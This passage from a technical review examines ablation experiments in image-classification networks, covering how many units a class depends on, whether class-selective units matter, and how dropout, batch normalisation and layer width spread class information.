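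Part of this result is unsurprising, because overall accuracy is likely to hold up if the list excludes the generally important filters, whose loss would lower it most. Because of this exclusion, 40 is also not an estimate of the size of the smallest necessary set. Disabling the 30 generally important filters reduces the whole network to guessing, which also destroys recognition of carousels unless the damaged network labels every image "carousel". The experiment does establish that a class can also have a small necessary set whose loss leaves recognition of most other classes intact.

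### Four units, twenty units and 365 classes

The VGG-16 experiment of Bau and colleagues is the most thorough of the removal tests, with 100 held-out images for each of the 365 scene classes. For ski resorts, the four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Setting these four to zero lowered balanced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, which is well over half of the drop to 53.5% caused by removing the top 20. If false alarms were rare, the network recognised about 63 in 100 ski resort images when intact, 28 without the four units and 7 without the 20.

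Ski resorts are typical in this respect. Removing each class's own top 20 units lowered balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, which corresponds to about 6 recognised images in 100. If no class scored below 50%, that average means at most a fifth of the classes stayed at 65% or above. Keeping only the top 20 units and removing the other 492 lowered balanced accuracy by 3.6 points on average.

Overall accuracy fell by only 0.7 points when ski resorts lost their 20 units because most other classes have few of those units in their own top 20. The 365 lists of 20 have 7,300 places for 512 units, so the average unit is on 14 lists and very few can belong to only one class. But two random lists share only 0.8 units on average, so a typical other class loses about one of its top 20. The measured accuracies are consistent with this. A fall of 0.7 points over 365 classes adds up to about 256 points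 of class accuracy. Ski resorts account for about 56 of these, which leaves about half a point for each of the other classes, though classes that also depend on snow and mountains presumably lost more.

### How 77.7% fits with 2.1%

Keeping only the 20 ski resort units left balanced accuracy on ski resorts at 77.7% but overall accuracy at 2.1%. Balanced accuracy here measures only whether the network can tell ski resorts from other scenes, so a kitchen labeled as a beach counts as correct, although it counts as an error in overall accuracy.

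Balanced accuracy also gives the 100 ski resort images as much weight as the 36,400 other images, so quite different behaviours can produce 77.7%. The rows below are invented examples that each average 77.7%.

| Ski resorts accepted | Other scenes rejected | Images accepted as ski resorts | Share of these that are ski resorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65.4% | about 12,700 | 0.7% |
| 70% | 85.4% | about 5,400 | 1.3% |
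| 60% | 95.4% | about 1,700 | 3.5% |
| 56% | 99.4% | about 270 | 20% |

In the top row, the network finds nearly every ski resort, but more than 99% of the images it labels as ski resorts show something else. In the bottom row, it misses almost half of the ski resorts, and one in five of the images it labels as ski resorts is correct. An overall accuracy of 2.1% is possible in every row, since it requires only about 770 correct labels among 36,500 images.

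Which row comes closest depends partly on the rule for accepting an image as a ski resort. "Ski resort" might need the highest of the 365 scores, or its score might only need to pass some threshold. Bau and colleagues call the test a balanced two-way classification problem in the main text of their article, but do not give the rule there. If the highest score decides, many false alarms are plausible, because the removed units include most of the evidence for kitchens and beaches. If the rule is a threshold, the 2.1% has no bearing on false alarms.

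The ambiguity affects only the claim that the 20 units are sufficient. At 77.7%, they separate ski resorts from a typical other scene much better than chance, but they may not pick out ski resorts from a realistic mix of pictures. The evidence that they are necessary is firmer, because at 53.5% the network accepts ski resorts hardly more often than other scenes, whichever rule it uses.

### The "essence" of a class

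Leino and colleagues ran a similar test of sufficiency with an explicit rule: the network assigns an image to the class only if that class has the highest score. They used the first fully connected layer, with 4,096 units, of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. For each of five randomly chosen classes, they kept the units with the largest positive internal influence on the class score and some of those with the most negative influence, and set the rest to zero. They called the kept units the "essence" of the class. They tried many set sizes and reported the one with the best recall, which is the same as class accuracy. For comparison, they also chose units by average activation.

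| Class | Recall of the intact network | Best set chosen by influence | Best set chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 14% | 71% | 21% |
| Bonnet | 62% | 92% | 77% |
| Park bench | 52% | 71% | 63% |
| Sloth bear | 36% | 75% | 44% |
| Pelican | 65% | 95% | 79% |

The best sets of units chosen by influence contained less than a quarter of the layer. As few as 1% of the units, about 41, could match the intact network's recall. Sets chosen by activation needed at least half of the layer to match it.

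Matching the intact network is not always a demanding standard, because the intact network recognises only 14% of chainsaw images. Leino and colleagues chose the set sizes by recall and describe no separate images for the final measurement, so the results for the best sets are probably slightly inflated, but this could hardly explain a rise from 14% to 71%.

They report a precision of 1.0 in every case, meaning no image of another class was accepted. That looks much better than the worst rows of the ski resort table. But precision depends on how many images of other classes were tested, which they do not state. On the full ImageNet validation set, with 50 images in each of 1,000 classes, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about 50 false alarms and reduce precision to around 50%, even if the network found every image of the class. At that rate, a small test sample could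 easily contain no false alarms.

Leino and colleagues found further evidence that a class has its own set of units. They removed units in order of influence and recorded how fast the class score fell, first ranking the units separately for each picture and then once for the whole class. The score fell almost as fast with the class ranking as with the separate rankings, so the units that matter for one picture of a class are largely those that matter for the others.

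### Why a class can gain when units go

Recall in the chainsaw test rose fivefold after the network had lost most of a layer. Removing units can help a class because some units reduce the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class. In the ski resort experiment, removing some of the least important units also improved balanced accuracy.

Meyes and colleagues saw such gains throughout their digit network. Removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. Removing two other units separately raised accuracy on fives by 3.1 and 0.5 points, and removing both together raised it by 5.2 points. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training sacrifices accuracy on a few images of one digit to get many more images of the other digits right.

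They also found that some classes improved in VGG-19 when they disabled groups of similar filters, up to a quarter of a layer at a time. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the five highest scores. The gains occurred mainly in layers where the damage had little effect overall. They are weaker evidence than the gains for digits, because a few of the 1,000 ImageNet classes will always improve by luck. The slight gains that Zhou and colleagues noticed in scene classes with no visible connection to the removed unit are weaker evidence for the same reason.

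A network can also gain accuracy on a class by giving that answer more often. If a damaged digit network labels more images "5", it will label more of the real fives correctly, but it will also mislabel many threes and eights. Class accuracy counts only the real fives, so it doesn't include those errors. Overall accuracy fell by 25.4 points in that experiment, so some of the gain may well have come about this way. Measuring how much would require counting how often the network labeled other digits "5".

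Ghorbani and Zou report a case in which the average improved too. They trained SqueezeNet to tell men from women in celebrity photographs and tested it on a second collection with equal numbers of black women, white women, black men and white men. They then disabled the filters with the most negative Shapley values for accuracy on this second collection, without retraining. This raised accuracy on black women from 54.7% to 81.9% and average accuracy over the collection from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell slightly.

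Pruning for a single class can also raise accuracy on that class. *Task-specific CNN size reduction through content-specific pruning* prunes three networks for one class at a time, at ratios between 5% and 20%, across ten classes that include bicycles, cars, vans and buses. In one network, accuracy on bicycles, cars and vans exceeded that of both the unpruned network and separate networks trained for one class. Other classes did not exceed both, and the classes that benefited differed between the three networks. In a related experiment, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) report in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* that deleting units selective for objects improved classification.

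Some units support a class and others work against it, which complicates the idea of a class "depending on" units. A sufficient set can outperform the full layer because it leaves out the opposing units.

### Distributed codes and small necessary sets

In 2014 Agrawal and colleagues called the last convolutional layer a distributed code. In 2020 Bau and colleagues concluded that a network relies on a small number of units for most of its accuracy on a class. The table lists the experiments' results, given as medians or averages where a test covered many classes.

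| Experiment | Units tested | Classifier on top | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues, kept | 256 filters, one layer | Newly trained for each set | Average precision | 40 filters (16%) give 90% of full performance |
| Zhou and colleagues, removed | 256 units, one layer | Original | Class accuracy | 10 units (4%) cost over 40 points |
| Bau and colleagues, removed | 512 units, one layer | Original | Balanced accuracy | Without 20 units (4%), 53.0% |
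| Bau and colleagues, kept | 512 units, one layer | Original | Balanced accuracy | 20 units (4%) alone cost 3.6 points |
| Leino and colleagues, kept | 4,096 units, one layer | Original | Recall | As few as 1% match the intact network |
| Ghorbani and Zou, removed | 17,216 filters, all layers | Original | Class accuracy | 40 filters (0.2%) cause a steep fall in four classes |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as few units. Agrawal and colleagues compared their counts with a single grandmother cell, so 40 filters was many, while Bau and colleagues compared 20 units with a layer of 512. By Agrawal and colleagues' standard, a class that needs 20 units also has a distributed code.

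The shares of the layer still differ by a factor of four, 16% against 4%, even though the two tests that kept only some units had similar targets. With only 20 units, VGG-16 scored 27.7 points above chance on ski resorts, which is 88% of the intact network's 31.4 points and close to the 90% mark used in 2014.

The gap most likely comes from the difference in performance measures. Average precision falls whenever an object of another class ranks above one of the right class, so a few thousand false alarms would lower it sharply, while balanced accuracy can stay at 77.7% with more than 12,000 of them. Some of the 40 filters in the 2014 count may serve to rule out similar objects, which hardly improves balanced accuracy. Training new classifiers should have had the opposite effect and made the 2014 counts smaller. The choice of classes may also matter a little. Bau and colleagues tested the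 scene network on the classes it had learned, and the 2014 counts also shrank somewhat after fine-tuning on the PASCAL classes.

A researcher could test how much of the gap the measure explains by keeping only the 20 units working, ranking all 36,500 scene images by their ski resort score, and computing the average precision. If the result were far below 90% of the intact network's average precision, the two studies would agree.

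The removal experiments are also compatible with a distributed code, because they show only which units the network's own later layers use. Information about a class can be spread widely over a layer even when the trained network gets most of what it uses from a few units, as Nanda and colleagues' test of a random fifth of a layer suggests.

It is less clear how far these counts apply to other networks. Apart from the count for the small digit network, they come from convolutional designs of 2012 to 2015, and two networks of the same design can differ. Meyes and colleagues trained their digit network 20 more times from different starting weights. On average, the digits 1 and 4 depended more on particular units than the digit 2 did, but some networks did not follow this pattern, and a digit that depended on a few units in one network could be spread over many in another. A count such as 20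 units for ski resorts therefore describes one trained network, and another training run might give a different number. For vision transformers, the 2026 contribution-decomposition study measured how specific the damage to a class is, not how many units the class needs.

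## Are the units that respond most to a class the ones it depends on?

Removing a unit that responds to beds harms the recognition of bedrooms. If responses always predicted such damage, researchers could find the units a class depends on by recording activations, without ablating anything. Experiments since 2018 have produced conflicting results on how well responses predict damage, partly because some measured damage to the whole network and others measured damage to single classes.

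### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues adapted a common measure of selectivity from neuroscience. They average a unit's activation over all test images of each class, and for a channel also over all positions in its feature map. The class with the highest average is the unit's preferred class. If m₁ is the average response to the preferred class and m₂ the average response to all the others, then

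selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂).

The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. The table gives the index for four invented units in a network with ten classes.

| Average responses to the ten classes | m₁ | m₂ | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to one class, 1.5 to each of the others | 6 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.06 to one class, 0.015 to each of the others | 0.06 | 0.015 | 0.60 |
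| 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| 0 to one class, 2 to each of the others | 2 | 1.78 | 0.06 |

The first unit responds four times as strongly to its preferred class as to the others, so its index is (6 − 1.5) / (6 + 1.5) = 0.60. The second has the same index, although its output is a hundredth as large and may have almost no effect on the next layer. The third carries a little information about every class, and Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index is low for such units. The fourth distinguishes one class perfectly by not responding to it, but its index is close to zero.

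The index also doesn't measure how later layers use a unit's output. Two units with identical responses have the same selectivity even if the next layer gives one large weights and the other weights of zero.

### Damage to the whole network

Morcos and colleagues compared selectivity with ablation damage in three networks: a fully connected network for MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They removed one unit at a time and recorded the rise in test loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. They computed the rank correlation between each unit's selectivity and the rise in loss when it was removed. This correlation is 1 if the two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

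The correlation was 0.095 for MNIST, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

The negative correlation for CIFAR-10 comes mostly from the early layers. Selectivity rises with depth, while ablation does more damage in early layers than in late ones, so pooling all layers would produce some negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. But depth is not the whole explanation, because the correlation was still negative in early layers when Morcos and colleagues computed it layer by layer. They found no relationship in later layers.

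They also repeated the experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the label and counts information about many classes. It generally predicted damage poorly too, although there was some relationship in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network. The index's low scores for units like the third one in the table therefore can't be the main reason for the weak correlations.

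Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units may even be harmful, partly because batch normalisation, a training technique that often improves accuracy, made units less selective. The correlations support this only weakly, because a unit is harmful only if the network does better without it, and a correlation of −0.428 means that losing a selective unit tends to harm the network less than losing an unselective one.

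### Damage to the worst-hit class

Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison on their AlexNet trained on scenes, measuring both the drop in overall accuracy and the largest drop in any one class. They confirmed that removing more selective units lowered overall accuracy less. But it also caused a larger drop in the worst-hit class, and that relationship was particularly strong.

The plots show a drop in accuracy as a negative number. The positive correlation between selectivity and the change in overall accuracy therefore means that removing more selective units does less overall damage. For the worst-hit class the correlation is negative, which means that removing more selective units does more damage to that class.

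Both results can be true because overall accuracy is an average over classes. Suppose that removing a selective unit lowers accuracy by 20 points on one scene class and by 0.05 points on each of the other 364, while removing an unselective unit lowers it by 0.3 points on every class. Removing the selective unit then lowers overall accuracy by about 0.1 points, a third as much as removing the unselective one, even though it lowers accuracy on that one class by more than 60 times as much.

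Setting ablated units to zero adds to this effect. A highly selective unit is already close to zero for most images of other classes, so fixing it at zero changes little for them.

Zhou and colleagues tested three other attributes of a unit. Class correlation, which compares the unit's activation with the probability the network gives a class, predicted damage to the worst-hit class about as well as selectivity did. Concept alignment, which measures how closely the areas where a unit is active match areas people have labeled as a bed, a tree or another visual concept, was a weaker predictor, perhaps because one concept can help identify many classes. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights was the only attribute that correlated positively with damage both overall and to the worst-hit class.

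They then tried to predict which class would lose the most accuracy without a given unit. They trained five copies of the network from different random starting weights, fitted a simple classifier to the units of three copies and tested it on the units of the other two. The classifier predicted the right class for 38.08% of the units from their selectivity for all 365 classes, 38.28% from class correlation, 38.67% from concept alignment and 39.06% from all three combined. A random guess would be right 0.27% of the time.

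The four results are practically the same. The two test networks have 512 units in the layer, so the percentages correspond to 195, 196, 198 and 200 correct predictions. These percentages may understate how predictable the units are, because when all of a unit's drops are small, chance can easily determine which class appears to have the largest one.

The 38% success rate shows that a unit's pattern of responses contains information about which class depends on it most, even when that is not the class the unit responds to most. The classifier could learn, for example, that units that respond most to bedrooms matter most to youth hostels. The share of units for which the two classes are the same may therefore differ from 38%.

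### Selective units that also respond strongly

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested whether the size of a unit's response matters as well as its selectivity. They used AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet. For each class and layer, they measured a unit's selectivity as its average response to that class minus its average response to other classes. They divided the units into four bands by selectivity and each band into four groups by average activation, which gave 16 groups of equal size.

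They then tested each group in two ways. First, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the class from the activations of those units alone. Second, they ablated the group in the original network and counted how many places the correct class fell in the ranking of class scores.

The probes did best with units that respond either much more or much less to the class than to others. In the ablations, however, removing units that respond less to the class did not impair recognition of it. Removing the units that were both most selective for the class and most active usually did by far the most damage. Without them, bookcases fell by nearly 300 places in the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, while juncos, a kind of bird, never fell by more than 60 in any layer.

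The last result may partly reflect the method. Ablation sets a unit's output to zero, so it barely changes a unit whose output is already close to zero on junco pictures. Removing that unit would do more harm on pictures of other birds, which the network might then misclassify as juncos. Measuring how far the correct class falls on junco pictures cannot detect those errors.

The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In MobileNetV2, strongly active units mattered even when they were less selective, and in ResNet101 several other groups also caused large drops. Hayne and colleagues tested 50 classes in AlexNet but only eight in each of the other networks, so the differences between networks are less certain than the result for AlexNet.

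A unit that responds strongly to a class can also lower that class's score. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* estimates how much each channel in ResNet-50 raises or lowers the network's highest class score. It groups channels into recurring patterns, once by these contributions and once by activation alone. For each ImageNet class, it then takes the pattern most closely correlated with the class and ablates its most prominent channels. Eliminating recognition of a class took fewer removals when the channels were chosen by contribution than when they were chosen by activation. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders, with little effect on other classes.

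Selecting units by their response can still work well. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found 26 neurons in a general-purpose audio model that were specific to both classical music and jazz. Setting them to zero affected the model's classification of individual genres, while removing random neurons had no effect.

### Can a network do without selective units?

Ablation shows what a network loses when a unit disappears after training. It does not show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by changing the quantity that training minimises:

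loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity.

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They left out the output layer and averaged selectivity within each layer before averaging across layers, so that wide layers would not dominate. They trained 20 networks for each value of α.

In ResNet18, trained on 200 classes of small ImageNet pictures, average selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6% without a penalty. With a penalty of α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy did not differ significantly from the unpenalized network's. A unit with a selectivity of 0.12 responds only about 27% more strongly to its preferred class than to the others, while a unit at 0.35 responds about twice as strongly. Accuracy dropped only when average selectivity fell to around 0.10 or below.

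The other two networks did not improve, but they lost little accuracy. ResNet20, a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, kept its accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5 and lost about two points when selectivity fell nearly to zero. A version of VGG16 lost about one point when selectivity fell by a factor of ten.

Even the smallest reward for selectivity significantly lowered accuracy in ResNet18, and at α = 5 accuracy had dropped to about 25%. In ResNet20, the reward also produced many units that never responded to anything, which could have explained the lower accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos changed the activation function so that no unit would permanently stop responding, but accuracy still fell sharply.

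A network could lower the penalty by spreading a class signal over several units, so that no single unit is selective but a weighted sum of them is. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sums and found that these also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they stayed about as selective as before. This makes sense, because the output layer needs weighted sums that distinguish the classes. Near the output, the penalty seems to have spread much of the class signal across units without removing it.

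These results do not contradict those of Zhou and colleagues. A class can depend on selective units in an ordinary network even if a network trained without such units would recognise the class just as well. Leavitt and Morcos measured only overall accuracy, so we cannot tell from their results whether a class depends on more units in a low-selectivity network than in an ordinary one.

### Selective units in early training

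Training produces selective units even though networks can manage with far fewer of them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why by tracking ten ResNet-50 networks through 90 epochs, or passes through the ImageNet training images. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four of ResNet-50's successive groups of layers. It then fell within a few epochs in the first three groups but stayed high in the last.

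At several points in training, they removed channels cumulatively, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In the first and third groups of layers, removing selective channels did more damage in the first epochs than later, though this was less clear in the second group. But at every stage, removing random channels did more damage than removing selective ones in all three groups, so selective channels in these layers were less important than average even early in training.

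Ranadive and colleagues also applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three groups of layers, at a very high strength (α = −20). Accuracy remained well below normal when they applied it from the start, but the network did almost as well as one without a penalty when they waited until after the fifth epoch. Waiting just one epoch helped about as much. At α = −1, the starting time made little difference.

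They speculate that a network behaves almost linearly early in training, so that later layers can pass on crude class signals from earlier ones. As training continues, they suggest, the network finds better solutions, and the selective units in early layers remain as leftovers. In support, they found that the activations of early and late layers were much more similar in the first epochs than afterwards.

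Part of the damage in the penalty experiment may come from any large disturbance at the start of training, whether it raises or lowers selectivity. Strongly rewarding selectivity in the first four epochs also reduced accuracy. A network that had the penalty only during those epochs caught up by epoch 20, so missing the early rise in selectivity did no permanent harm.

### Where the results still conflict

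Morcos et al. and Zhou et al. disagree mostly because they measured different outcomes. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), which tests whether large weights are important, makes the same distinction between the two studies.

This explanation works less well for CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, so serious damage to one should show in the average. But Morcos and colleagues found no relationship in the later layers between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it. Either selective units matter less to single classes in such networks, or other units can replace them. Measuring damage over all classes together isn't enough to tell which is true.

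Studies also disagree about the last layers of large networks. Ranadive and colleagues found that in the final group of layers in ResNet-50, removing the most selective channels first did more damage than removing random ones. They describe this as agreeing with Morcos and colleagues, who reported no relationship between selectivity and damage in later layers of their own 50-layer ResNet. Both studies measured overall accuracy rather than accuracy on single classes, so the choice of measure can't explain the difference.

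Redundancy might explain the different results, because Morcos and colleagues removed one channel at a time, while Ranadive and colleagues removed many selective channels together, which can also remove the channels that would compensate for a lost one. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Amjad, Liu and Geiger that found the same difference. Removing single units confirmed the result of Morcos and colleagues, while removing units cumulatively suggested that selectivity was beneficial.

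It is also uncertain how these findings carry over to much larger models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons whose responses recur across independently trained vision models with up to 5 billion parameters. These shared neurons become more selective as models grow, while the rest remain less selective. A model with ten times as many neurons has only about three to five times as many shared ones, so the shared neurons make up a smaller fraction of larger networks. Their responses alone do not establish how much any class depends on them.

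## What makes class information concentrate in few units or spread over many?

Two networks of the same design can spread the information about a class over quite different numbers of units, depending on the training data and the training method. Researchers have varied the labels, regularisation, layer width and number of classes. Most measured overall accuracy or the damage from removing single units, and few counted how many units a class depends on, so several of the conclusions about classes below are inferences.

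### Memorised labels

A network can learn its training pictures by finding what the pictures of a class have in common or by memorising each picture's label. Morcos and colleagues forced memorisation by randomly shuffling a share of the labels, which left no pattern linking those pictures to their labels. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with different shares of shuffled labels, then removed more and more units in random order. They removed units from every layer of the MNIST networks, but only channels from the last three layers of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. They measured accuracy on the training pictures, where every network started near 100%, because no network can predict a shuffled label for a new picture.

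In all three cases, networks that had learned shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those that had learned true ones, although the curves did not always follow the share of shuffled labels exactly. Morcos and colleagues' explanation is that shuffled labels have no pattern to learn, so a network has to use more of its capacity, and therefore more of its units, to memorise them. Removing units at random is then more likely to remove one the network needs.

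Shuffled labels are an extreme case, but robustness also varied among 200 networks of one design trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels. These networks differed only in their starting weights, the order of the training pictures and the learning rate. The five that generalised best withstood random removal of units better than the five that generalised worst. Across all 200, robustness fell as generalisation error rose, but the networks formed separate clusters instead of a smooth trend. In another set of 192 CIFAR-10 networks, trained with 96 combinations of settings, the area under the removal curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

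A curve that drops early under random removal means the network needs many of its units and has few replacements for them, so memorisation seems to reduce redundancy across the whole network. Morcos and colleagues call this fragility "reliance on single directions", but random removal does not measure how concentrated class information is. If a class depends on 20 of 512 units, removing a random tenth of the layer removes only about two of them.

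The evidence suggests that information about a single memorised picture is concentrated in few units. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of the training pictures a wrong label, then searched greedily for the fewest units whose removal changed the network's answer to a given picture. Mislabelled pictures often needed only around five removals, about a third as many as correctly labelled ones, and the units were scattered over several layers. If different memorised pictures depend on different small sets of units, random removals will soon hit many of these sets, which would explain the early drop in the curves.

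Maini and colleagues also deliberately concentrated memorisation. During training they kept some units always active and gave each picture a few extra units that were active only when that picture came up. Switching off all the extra units afterwards cut accuracy on mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures from 99% to 3%, with little effect on the correctly labelled ones. The correctly labelled pictures that the network then got wrong were atypical or ambiguous. Unusual pictures of a class may therefore depend on a few units even when typical ones do not.

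### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a layer's units at each training step. A network trained this way can't rely on information held in only one unit, so training encourages it to store copies in several. Morcos and colleagues argue that it will make only as many copies as the dropout rate requires. If each unit drops out independently with probability p, all k copies are lost together with probability pᵏ. The table shows how many copies are needed to lose the information in at most 1% of training steps.

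| Dropout rate in training | Copies needed | Chance of losing every copy when half of the units go |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 25% |
| 30% | 4 | 6% |
| 50% | 7 | 0.8% |

A network trained at a rate of 10% is safe when a tenth of its units disappear but not when half of them do.

To test the argument, Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST networks on either true or shuffled labels, with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Both kinds of network lost little training accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster. Those trained on true labels were about equally robust at all three rates, so most of their robustness probably came from regularities in the data and not from copies made in response to dropout.

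Zhou and colleagues tested how dropout affects individual classes in an AlexNet trained on scenes, which normally uses dropout only in its fully connected layers. They added dropout to the fifth and last convolutional layer, switching off a random half of the channels in each training batch, which lowered overall accuracy by 2%. Removing any single unit from that layer then caused a much smaller drop in accuracy for the class it affected most. They conclude that dropout scattered the class information across the layer. The number of units that matched a visual concept, such as a bed or a tree, also fell sharply.

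In the fourth convolutional layer, which had no dropout, the largest class drops became bigger, which Zhou and colleagues describe as compensation. Dropout seems to have moved some of the dependence on single units down a layer, so a flat curve in one layer is weak evidence that the whole network has become less concentrated. The flat curve in the fifth layer could mean that a class draws on many different units there, or on a few that have copies. Removing units one at a time can't distinguish the two, and Zhou and colleagues report no greedy search on the network with dropout.

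### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each channel's values so that they have a standard average and spread over a batch of training pictures, then applies a learned scale and offset. Neither paper on its effects establishes why it would spread class information. One plausible reason is that centring a channel's values around zero before the activation function makes it respond to about half the pictures, whereas a channel that responds to a single class outputs zero for most of them. The learned offset can undo this, but only if training adjusts it to do so.

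Morcos and colleagues trained four CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalisation and four without. The networks with batch normalisation were consistently and substantially more robust to the random removal of channels. In the networks without it, many channels were highly selective for one class and others never responded. Channels in the normalised networks were much less selective, but their activations had higher mutual information with the class label. The average channel therefore carried more class information, spread over several classes.

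Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to all five convolutional layers of their scene network, with little effect on its overall accuracy. In every layer, the largest drops in class accuracy from removing a single unit became smaller. Dropout gave a different result, perhaps because batch normalisation left no convolutional layer untreated and able to compensate.

The effect of batch normalisation has limits. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* reports that removing 2% of a layer's channels greatly reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on black widow spiders, even though the network uses batch normalisation throughout.

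### How units divide up a class during training

Pictures of one class can differ a great deal. Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, in *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations* (2026), studied how units come to specialise in part of a class. They built artificial data from 30 patterns, each with five active entries in a list of 500 numbers, added random noise and grouped the patterns into two classes. They then trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, using labels that gave each example's class but not its pattern.

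They tracked the units with the most influence on the output and recorded each unit's average input for every pattern. Within the class a unit supported, patterns that already excited the unit came to excite it more, and the others less. They call this winner-take-most. Some units ended up separating two patterns of the same class more strongly than patterns of different classes.

Their explanation starts from the random initial weights, which make each unit slightly more responsive to some patterns than to others. An example that leaves a unit at zero doesn't change that unit's weights, so the patterns that activate the unit most often affect its weights most. By about the sixth epoch, the network classifies the easy examples correctly, and most of the remaining error comes from difficult ones, which noise has made resemble the other class. Corrections for these examples weaken the unit's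 response to patterns that excite it only weakly, even though a stronger response would help the network classify those patterns. Other units, with different starting weights, come to respond to those patterns instead.

Peiffer and colleagues then did an "ablation study", in which they removed parts of this set-up rather than trained units. With a single hidden unit, with less noise, or without the activation function that sets negative values to zero, the units separated the two classes but ignored the patterns within them, and accuracy was only about 80%. Too much noise also hurt, because it hid the patterns and led the network to memorise.

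If the same thing happens with photographs, a class with several typical appearances would need several units, each responsible for some of its pictures. Removing one would lower accuracy on that class, but the network would stop recognising it only if most of them were removed. Peiffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard networks that separated subgroups within a class also generalised better, but they have demonstrated the mechanism only on simple two-class data.

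### Spare units in wide networks

Widening a network's layers usually leaves its accuracy unchanged or improves it, so the extra units must either help or do no harm. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, distinguished two kinds of spare unit: prunable units, whose removal hardly changes the output, and redundant units, whose activations are weighted sums of the activations of other units in the same layer.

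A redundant unit can't always be pruned safely, because a network can hold the same information in two units and still depend on both. An adapted version of their construction shows this. If a narrow network multiplies a unit's activation by a weight of 2, a wider network could get the same result from two identical copies of the unit with weights of 51 and −49. Removing either copy would change the output greatly, because the remaining weight would be 51 or −49 instead of 2. Retraining the next layer would fix this by setting the remaining weight to 2.

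Casper and colleagues trained AlexNet, ResNet and Inception networks at widths from a quarter to four times the standard size, though hardware limits restricted them to smaller versions of Inception-v3. They measured prunability as the share of units they could remove at random before 20% of the network's labels changed. In this test, they removed single positions of a feature map from convolutional layers instead of whole channels. To measure redundancy, they counted how many independent directions account for 95% of the variation in a layer's activations and treated the rest as redundant.

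Doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units, redundant units or both in every kind of network tested. Redundant units did not more than double in Inception-v3, and neither did prunable units in a ResNet56 trained on random labels. In an untrained network, both numbers would only double on average, so training produces the excess. The size of the random starting weights shifted the balance between prunable and redundant units, while dropout, weight decay and data augmentation had only modest effects on the trend.

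The number of units that were neither prunable nor redundant also grew as the layers widened, but more slowly than the layers did, which affects how small a wide network can be made. This suggests that a single class depends on a smaller share of the units in wider layers, though possibly on a larger number of them. Casper and colleagues did not test this for any one class, because they counted changed labels over all test images.

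### A random fifth of a layer

Nanda and colleagues call the redundancy they found diffused because almost any sufficiently large random set of units does nearly as well as the full layer. Besides the ResNet50 described earlier, they tested other network designs trained on ImageNet. The table converts their results into the number of random units from the last hidden layer that a new output layer needed to reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

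| Network | Units in the layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Pets (37 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S16, a vision transformer | 384 | 115 | 77 | 192 | 192 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 102 | 51 | 256 | 256 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 205 | 205 | 1,024 | 1,638 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 102 | 102 | 410 | 1,024 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 205 | 205 | 819 | 819 |

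For CIFAR-10, the share of the layer needed ranges from 5% to 30%, but the number of units ranges only from 102 to 205. These counts are rough because Nanda and colleagues tried a limited number of set sizes. When they trained versions of ResNet50 with narrower last layers, the redundancy gradually disappeared. With only eight units in the layer, a new output layer needed about 90% of them to come close to the full layer's performance.

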